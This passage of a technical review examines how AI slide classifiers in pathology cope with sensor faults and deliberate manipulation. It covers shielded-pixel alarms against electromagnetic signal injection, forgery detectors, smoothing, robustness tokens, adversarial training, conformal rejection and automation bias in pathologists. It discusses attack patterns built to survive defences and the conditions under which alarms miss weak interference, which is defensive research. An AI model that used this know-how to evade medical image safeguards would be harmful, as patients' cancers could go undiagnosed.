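The main weakness of the JSD is that it measures only changes in attention, as the 1,000-tile slide from the earlier calculations shows. When ten corrupted tiles captured most of the attention, the JSD was 0.30 and the model missed the cancer, so an alarm based on attention could have worked. When the fault instead lowered every tile's value by 1.5, the model also missed the cancer, but the attention weights didn't change, so the JSD was 0. The JSD can also cause false alarms, because it can be large when attention moves from one group of tumour tiles to another with the same values, even though the prediction is unchanged.

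An alarm would also work only if the model's attention fell on the right tissue in good scans. In *Beyond accuracy*, published in PLOS ONE, Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) tested this on three collections: CAMELYON16, a set of skin tumours from dogs, and breast cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. They compared each model's tile scores or attention weights with tumour outlines and called the match "reliability".

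The table gives three measures of how well tile scores identify tumour, each averaged over the three collections. Mutual information is how much a tile's score reduces the uncertainty about whether the tile contains tumour. Spearman's correlation measures whether tumour tiles tend to rank higher by score. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is high when the top-scoring tiles are mostly tumour and include most of the tumour.

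| Model | Mutual information | Spearman | AUPRC | Slide AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of tile probabilities | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| ACMIL (several attention maps) | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| MADMIL (several attention maps) | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Attention pooling | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Max pooling | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The researchers rank the simplest model first, which gives each tile a probability and averages them, and call it a "strong, trustworthy baseline". That judgement is hard to accept for small tumours. On CAMELYON16, the model had the best tile scores by a wide margin, but its slide-level AUROC was 0.58, barely above chance. The tile scores evidently pointed to the tumour, but averaging them with the scores of thousands of healthy tiles hid the signal.

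Max pooling's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because reliability in this sense depends partly on how researchers extract the map. For that row, the researchers scored only which tiles the model had selected, which gives almost no information about the rest of the tumour. When they instead used tile probabilities from a version of max pooling, mutual information rose from 0.00 to 0.23 and AUPRC from 0.49 to 0.76.

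A map can match the tumour outlines and still not explain the prediction. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested maps against the model's own behaviour. They sorted a slide's tiles by their score on the map, removed them one percent at a time and recalculated the prediction after each step. They did this once starting with the highest-scoring tiles and once starting with the lowest. If a map is faithful, removing the top tiles first should change the prediction quickly, and removing the bottom tiles first should hardly change it. The measure is the gap between the two curves:

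faithfulness = (average output, lowest tiles first) − (average output, highest tiles first)

The researchers compared six kinds of map in 60 settings, which combined ten datasets, two foundation models and three types of aggregator. On every slide, they ranked the six maps and a random map from 1 (best) to 7. A simple method called Single, which gives the model one tile at a time and records its prediction, had the best average rank, 1.8. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction backwards through the network, came next with 2.1. Attention was among the methods that averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in many cases it was hardly better than the random map. It did somewhat better in classification than in predicting survival or continuous quantities.

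Similarly, Li and Su found that keeping only the tiles selected by attention lowered the average F1 across classes by 0.078, so those tiles didn't contain all the evidence the models needed. In *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) changed the training to give attention more influence on the prediction. Removing the top tiles then reduced the model's confidence more than it did with ordinary attention pooling. This suggests that the weakness comes partly from how developers train these models and is not inherent to attention.

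On this evidence, attention maps alone can't be relied on to detect a damaged scan. A map that suddenly concentrates on a straight band or the edge of a field deserves a closer look, but an unchanged map is no evidence that the scan is sound. The single-tile method is more promising for models with attention pooling, because it produces the tile values v_k from the earlier equation and would show a drop of 1.5 in all of them. But none of these studies corrupted the scans, so we don't know how well any of the maps would reveal a sensor fault.

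### What a robustness test should report

A reader needs at least the following to judge how much a fault harms a slide classifier:

- The numbers of patients, cancer slides and cancer-free slides, along with the type and severity of the fault. Slides that the software couldn't process belong in the results as failures, or a fault that wipes out the tissue mask will seem harmless.
- Sensitivity and specificity on the clean and corrupted scans, at a threshold fixed in advance, with confidence intervals from a paired method.
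- Four counts of flipped slides: cancers newly missed, cancers newly found, new false alarms and false alarms that disappeared. The same counts for two clean scans give the baseline.
- Sensitivity for each range of tumour size, with the number of slides in each.
- AUROC on both sets of scans, and a plot of the logits for cancer and cancer-free slides, which together distinguish shifted scores from a damaged ranking.
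- The spread of these results over several training runs.

Most of these measurements require no extra work once someone has scanned the slides twice. The exception is tumour size, which a pathologist has to measure.

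## How manipulation can be detected and its harm limited

The sensor is the best place to detect an injected signal, because every later check must work with an image that mixes interference with tissue. Few cameras check for injected signals there. Later defences work on the finished image, in the classifier or through the pathologist, and each would miss some attacks.

### Pixels shielded from light

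Many image sensors have some pixels that are covered by an opaque layer but otherwise identical to the rest. Since no light reaches these pixels, they record only the background noise of the electronics, which the camera subtracts from the picture. An injected signal affects them too, and it is easier to detect there because no image of the tissue obscures it.

In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (September 2026), Zhang and colleagues built a detector that uses an image sensor's shielded pixels. They tested it on four CMOS sensor models while varying the strength, duration, distance and direction of the interference, the length of the camera cable and the temperature of the sensor. Most manufacturers don't give users access to the shielded pixels, so they imitated them by covering ordinary pixels and reading the raw values.

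The most useful sign was how much the shielded pixels varied within an image. Their standard deviation averaged 1.5 without interference and 40.4 with it. The table shows how well an alarm based on this standard deviation worked. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacked images the alarm misses equals the share of clean images it wrongly flags.

| Sensor | AUROC of the alarm | Equal error rate |
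|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 0.996 | 2.7% |
| IMX219 | 0.980 | 4.2% |
| IMX378 | 0.991 | 1.2% |
| IMX708 | 0.992 | 0.9% |

With the OV5647, for example, the alarm detected 97.3% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. Temperatures between 14 and 50 °C made little difference. The shielded pixels also reacted to interference so weak that the coloured strips were barely noticeable. Checking an image took about a seventh of a millisecond on a small, cheap computer. A neural network was almost perfect at the same task but roughly a thousand times slower.

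Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that checks each row separately. If the interference adds δ to a shielded pixel and the alarm threshold is θ, the probability of escaping detection in r rows is

P(no alarm) = N(θ − δ)^r

Here N(x) is the probability that ordinary noise is no higher than x. If an attacker has a 99% chance of escaping detection in one row, the chance of escaping in all 500 rows is 0.7%.

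This holds only if the noise in each row is independent, which the researchers assume. With δ = 0, the formula gives the probability that a clean image passes. If ordinary noise sets off the alarm in one row out of 1,000, about 86% of clean images with 2,000 rows will cause a false alarm. The threshold therefore has to be much stricter for a whole image than for one row, which makes weak interference more likely to go undetected.

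The researchers calculate that an attacker would have almost no chance of evading the alarm in 30 consecutive video frames. They raise the 2.7% miss rate to the 30th power, which assumes that misses in different frames are independent. But a signal weak enough to escape detection in one frame would probably escape it in the next one too.

If an area scanner takes 2,500 exposures of a slide, a false-alarm rate of 2.7% means about 68 flagged exposures on a scan without interference. Interference throughout the scan would raise that to about 2,430, which is easy to recognise. Interference during one exposure would add only one flag, which would not stand out among the false alarms. The scanner could deal with this by photographing every flagged field again while the slide is still in place, which would add less than 3% to the number of exposures.

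CCD sensors need separate tests. Interference disturbs whole rows in a CMOS sensor but individual pixels in a CCD, so it may not affect a CCD's shielded pixels at the end of each row. An attacker who could place patterns as precisely as Ren and colleagues did might also switch the signal off whenever the camera reads its shielded pixels.

Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer confirmed their method is feasible. The manufacturer could build the alarm into the sensor's processing or give camera makers access to the shielded pixels. Nobody appears to have tested either option in a slide scanner.

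### Keeping the signal out

None of the extra shielding that Ren and colleagues tried completely removed the injected pattern. The shielding dimmed the pattern much more than it changed the hue, so a shielded camera might still record a faint false colour.

They also propose a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and weakens fast ones. It has to come before the converter that turns voltages into numbers. The injected signal is usually faster than the camera's pixel rate, so a filter there can separate it from the picture. Once the converter has sampled the signal, aliasing makes it look like a slow change in brightness, which a digital filter couldn't distinguish from a real one. The researchers write that cameras rarely have such filters, and they give no measurements of how well one works. A filter also wouldn't stop interference that enters the circuit between it and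 the converter.

Other researchers have protected simpler sensors by monitoring the surroundings for interference or by adding a duplicate circuit and comparing the two outputs. Zhang and colleagues consider duplicates impractical for cameras, because small differences between two circuits with millions of pixels would cause errors. An interference detector inside the scanner's cabinet seems more practical, although it might also react to harmless equipment nearby.

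The design of slide scanners allows two further checks, though neither appears in the published tests. A scanner controls its own light, so it could switch off the lamp between fields and read the whole sensor in darkness. Every pixel would then briefly act as a shielded pixel, but this check would miss interference that occurred only while the lamp was on. Area scanners also photograph the edges of neighbouring fields twice, so the software could flag tissue that looks different in the two exposures instead of blending the two images.

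### Recognising a manipulated image

If the sensor has no alarm, software can look for traces of manipulation in the finished image. Ren and colleagues tried two existing programs for detecting forged photographs. Noiseprint, which looks for breaks in the noise pattern typical of a camera model, failed completely on two of the four published examples, and on the other two it marked areas that didn't match the real injection. ManTraNet, a neural network trained to find unusual image features, detected the attack in most cases. It also marked scattered spots elsewhere, which may have been subtle traces of the interference. Slide scanners stitch and compress their images, and both steps could remove such traces.

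Wang and colleagues trained a detector specifically for their fixed noise pattern. The small version, with 0.69 million parameters, correctly classified 99.66% of attacked images and 98.69% of clean ones. A version about 25 times larger reached 99.78% and 99.52%.

These rates apply to single tiles. On a clean slide with 10,000 tiles, the small detector would wrongly flag about 131 tiles and the large one about 48. A pattern covering the whole slide would be obvious, since the small detector would flag nearly all the tiles. Damage from one exposure would affect about 60 tiles, which would be hard to distinguish from normal false alarms, especially because some tissues probably cause more of them than others.

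The bigger uncertainty is how well the detector would work on kinds of corruption it was not trained on. It could achieve these rates just by learning to recognise the fine grid and dark specks of the known pattern. Stripes from a sensor have neither, so the published rates do not show how accurately it would detect them. A fair test would train the detector on several kinds of corruption and test it on a different kind. The test should also include the faint bands and blur of ordinary scans, because staff would soon ignore a detector that flagged every imperfect scan.

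An attacker could also design a new pattern to deceive the detector, but Wang and colleagues didn't report a test of this.

### Scanning the slide again

Wang and colleagues' procedure traces a flagged image by rescanning the patient's slide and then a clean reference slide, but it can identify the wrong source. The right-hand column of this table adds explanations that the procedure leaves out.

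| New scan of the patient's slide | Scan of the clean reference slide | Source, according to Wang and colleagues | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Not needed | Network, archive or other digital infrastructure | Interference that stopped after the first scan |
| Flagged | Flagged | Scanner | Interference from a device near the scanner |
| Flagged | Clear | Patient's slide or coverslip | Interference that stopped between the two scans, or unusual tissue that causes a false alarm |

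A valid digital signature on the original file would suggest that the problem arose in the scanner or its surroundings rather than on the network. The laboratory could also scan the slide on a second machine in another room. If the detector still flags the new image, the cause is probably on the glass or in the tissue.

A new scan can also replace a false image, but something has to trigger the rescan. A laboratory that didn't trust its detector could rescan slides at random and compare the classifier's results on the original and new scans. This would be better at revealing a long-running attack than at protecting one targeted patient. If the laboratory rescanned 1% of its slides, it would have only a 1% chance of picking a particular attacked slide, but about a 63% chance of picking at least one of 100 attacked slides.

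### Smoothing and robustness tokens

Software could also try to remove the manipulation before the classifier processes the image. The pattern by Wang and colleagues consists mostly of fine detail, which smoothing blurs. A smoothing filter largely restored the accuracy of the seven foundation models they tested.

However, filtering also blurs the tissue. Wang and colleagues express this blurring as a loss of numerical aperture, a measure of how much fine detail a lens can capture. The mildest of their three filters made the image equivalent to one from a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.123, and the strongest reduced this to 0.0246. Dividing the wavelength of green light, 0.55 µm, by these values gives the finest repeating pattern that remains visible, about 4.5 µm with the mildest filter and 22 µm with the strongest. An unfiltered tile at 0.5 µm per pixel can show patterns as fine as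 1 µm. Many cell nuclei are 5–10 µm across, so even the mildest filter removes much of the texture inside them, and the strongest blurs neighbouring nuclei together.

The researchers call this loss of quality clinically unacceptable, which is a good reason not to smooth the image a pathologist reads. The laboratory could instead keep a sharp copy for the pathologist and smooth only the classifier's copy. The classifier might still recognise broad tissue types, as it did in these tests, but do worse on tasks that depend on the appearance of individual nuclei.

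A stronger objection to smoothing is that Wang and colleagues designed a pattern to survive it. They included the smoothing filter in the process that generated the pattern, which then lowered the accuracy of all seven models even when the filter was applied. Smoothing would also do little against broad stripes from a sensor.

The researchers then tried robustness tokens, a defence for vision transformers, which represent each small square of an image as a token. The defence adds a few extra tokens, trained to keep the model's features stable when someone alters the image. The researchers trained a separate set of these tokens for each foundation model.

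| Model | Clean images: without → with tokens | Attacked images: without → with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 97.4% → 97.3% | 12.3% → 14.4% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 96.4% → 97.2% | 48.7% → 10.0% |

The tokens barely helped UNI2-h and left Prov-GigaPath no better than guessing among the nine tissue types. They also lowered the accuracy of a third model, Virchow, on attacked images from 24.5% to 19.9%. The researchers suspect that the extra parameters created new weaknesses. These problems did not show up on clean images, where Prov-GigaPath even improved slightly, so a developer who tested only clean images would have thought the defence had worked.

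### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training has better evidence behind it. During training, the software repeatedly searches for the small change to each image that most confuses the network, then adjusts the network to withstand that change:

min_θ average over x of [ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, δ for the change, L for the network's error and ε for the most any pixel can change.

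*Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) adapts adversarial training to tissue images without using diagnostic labels. Its method, HSAT, trains the network to give similar features to images of the same tile, tiles from the same slide and tiles from the same patient. The attack used in training alters images to make these features less similar at all three levels, which exposes the network to more varied manipulation than an attack on single tiles would.

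The researchers trained the software on images from 243 patients with brain tumours and tested it on 60 others. The software assigned each tile to one of seven classes by finding the training tiles with the most similar features. The table gives slide-level accuracy for ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with attack strength in brightness levels out of 255.

| Training method | No attack | 4 levels | 8 levels |
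|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 85.6% | 27.6% | 10.5% |
| With attacks on single tiles | 60.3% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| HSAT | 77.4% | 75.5% | 71.2% |

Under the stronger attack, HSAT raised accuracy by about 61 percentage points. When the attacker designed the changes on a different network, HSAT-trained networks typically lost 3–4 points of accuracy, compared with 25–30 points for networks trained without attacks.

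HSAT lowered accuracy on clean slides by about 8 points, and most hospitals would expect nearly all their slides to be clean. Judged by accuracy alone, and assuming the stronger attack, its gains on attacked slides would offset this loss only if about 12% of slides were attacked. That threshold would fall if a deliberate error did much more harm than an ordinary one, but such a large loss is difficult to justify when nobody has confirmed an attack. A hospital could reduce the loss by using the robust model only as a second opinion and investigating slides on which the two models disagree.

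In the published reviews of HSAT, a senior reviewer recommended rejecting the paper because its attacks were too old to prove robustness, but two others supported it. Reviewers also criticised the use of a single dataset. Malik and colleagues replied that the method should generalise and that training needed about the same resources as other adversarial training.

The images in that dataset, OpenSRH, differ from ordinary pathology images because they come from stimulated Raman histology, which uses lasers to image fresh, unstained tissue. HSAT's classifier also had no attention-based aggregator, so the results don't show how a multiple-instance model for stained slides would perform.

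They also don't show whether HSAT would withstand sensor interference. The main tests allowed changes of up to 8 levels, and the researchers reported a similar benefit at 16 in their reply to the reviewers. Both limits are well below the changes that interference caused in digital CCD cameras. Training on simulated stripes and coloured strips would be more relevant. Developers could simulate these with existing software, but they would need to know what interference looks like in a scanner.

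### Rejecting unfamiliar slides

A classifier can also limit harm by declining to answer. TRUECAM is software that adds this ability to existing slide classifiers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the camera researchers, described it in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, June 2026). The detailed figures below come from their 2025 preprint, which focused on distinguishing two types of lung cancer.

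TRUECAM has three parts. The first changes the network so that its features keep unfamiliar images far from familiar ones and it gives less confident answers for the unfamiliar ones. The second discards tiles that don't help distinguish the two cancers. The third, conformal prediction, controls how often the software gives a wrong answer.

To use conformal prediction, developers set aside some slides with known diagnoses. They check what probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis on each slide, then choose a cutoff that, say, 95% of those probabilities meet. On a new slide, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability meets the cutoff. If it lists both cancers, the case is undecided and goes to a pathologist. In one test with a 95% target, the software left about 15 patients' cases undecided and reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4.

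This works only if new slides resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. When half the patients in a test had cancers from other organs, the software's list contained the right diagnosis for only 47.8% of all patients, against a target of 95%, because neither type of lung cancer could be correct for those with other cancers. TRUECAM therefore also tries to reject unfamiliar slides before classifying them.

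It separated other cancers from lung cancer fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.876 for an ordinary network. But when set to catch 99% of the other cancers, it also rejected 39% of the valid lung slides. A hospital that used such a strict setting would lose much of the software's benefit.

None of the tests described in Vanderbilt Health's summary of the published paper involved a deliberate attack. The tests used lung slides from two research collections, images chosen to be outside the model's scope, routine slides from a hospital in Hong Kong, and slides of cancers in several other organs. TRUECAM's error rates may therefore not hold for manipulated images, although it might reject some of them as unfamiliar.

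One reason for doubt is the way the preprint measured unfamiliarity. For an ordinary convolutional network, the best score was

unfamiliarity = 1 − average over tiles of (highest class probability)

This score is high when the model is unsure, but an attack can make a model confidently wrong. In the GhostShot example where a cancerous sample's predicted probability of cancer fell from 0.92 to 0.07, the probability of "no cancer" rose to 0.93. The highest class probability therefore rose from 0.92 to 0.93, so this formula would make the attacked sample look slightly more familiar than the original. TRUECAM alters the network and might have produced less confident scores, but the example shows why its developers need to test it against attacks.

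Discarding tiles also has uncertain effects. It might remove damaged tiles before they capture the classifier's attention. But in a lymph node with a small tumour, it might remove the only tiles containing tumour if a fault has made them ambiguous.

Conformal prediction may be more useful for noticing that a scanner has changed. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, a 2022 study of prostate biopsies, reports that the method could detect systematic differences with 49 samples from an unfamiliar scanner. A hospital could use it to check each week's slides for a persistent fault, but testing 49 slides as a group would be unlikely to reveal an attack on one of them. In the same study, conformal prediction reduced errors on unusual prostate tissue from 25% to 2%, but it marked 80% of the predictions as unreliable.

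### The pathologist as the last safeguard

The main safeguard Wang and colleagues rely on is disagreement between the pathologist and the software. It works only if the software's answer doesn't influence the pathologist.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI estimates influence pathology experts. In the study, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, as laboratories do to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for certain molecular tests. The experts made their estimates first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had limited time for half of the images.

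The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving a wrong AI estimate. This is called automation bias, and the rate is similar to the 6–11% found in other medical fields. The group's earlier paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), had already reported it. The 2026 paper adds an analysis of how much the experts shifted their estimates towards the AI's.

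A common way to measure this pull is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here, I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the AI's advice and F is the final estimate. If an expert first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI suggests 10% and the expert settles on 25%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the errors resulting from automation bias larger, but it didn't make the bias more frequent. Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI.

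The 7% doesn't measure how likely a pathologist is to miss an attack. It depends partly on how often the AI was wrong, and this AI made only natural mistakes. An attack could produce a larger error, which might be easier to notice or might mislead people more. The participants also included trainees and staff who weren't physicians, and they were estimating a percentage, which is different from finding a small tumour on a whole slide.

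The experiment weakens the claim that human review is the ultimate safeguard, at least when the pathologist sees the AI's answer before reaching a conclusion. But pathologists would probably not repeat most of the software's errors, particularly if they have already found the tumour.

Manipulation can therefore do less harm when the pathologist reads the slide before seeing the software's result, as with Paige Prostate. If an attack hid a tumour from the software, the pathologist would lose the software's prompt but would still have the first reading. If the laboratory also recorded the initial diagnosis, it could automatically rescan any slide where the software disagreed with it.

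### What the law requires

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions for internet-capable medical devices since March 2023. Manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide security updates, list the software components in the device and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The section doesn't set a minimum accuracy for AI under attack or require a test with deliberate electromagnetic interference. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 lists model evasion, in which someone alters the input to cause a wrong output, among the threats to AI that manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance isn't binding.

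The EU's AI Act goes further, but its requirements for high-risk medical devices are not yet binding in December 2026. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient to errors and faults, and to have appropriate measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. Cancer classifiers count as high-risk if they need outside certification as diagnostic devices. The Act's original timetable applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028.

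The EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices already covers part of the problem by requiring manufacturers to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks from electromagnetic effects and radio interference as far as possible. Whether deliberate interference with a slide scanner is reasonably foreseeable is debatable, but published attacks on microscope cameras make it harder for a manufacturer to claim it was unforeseeable.
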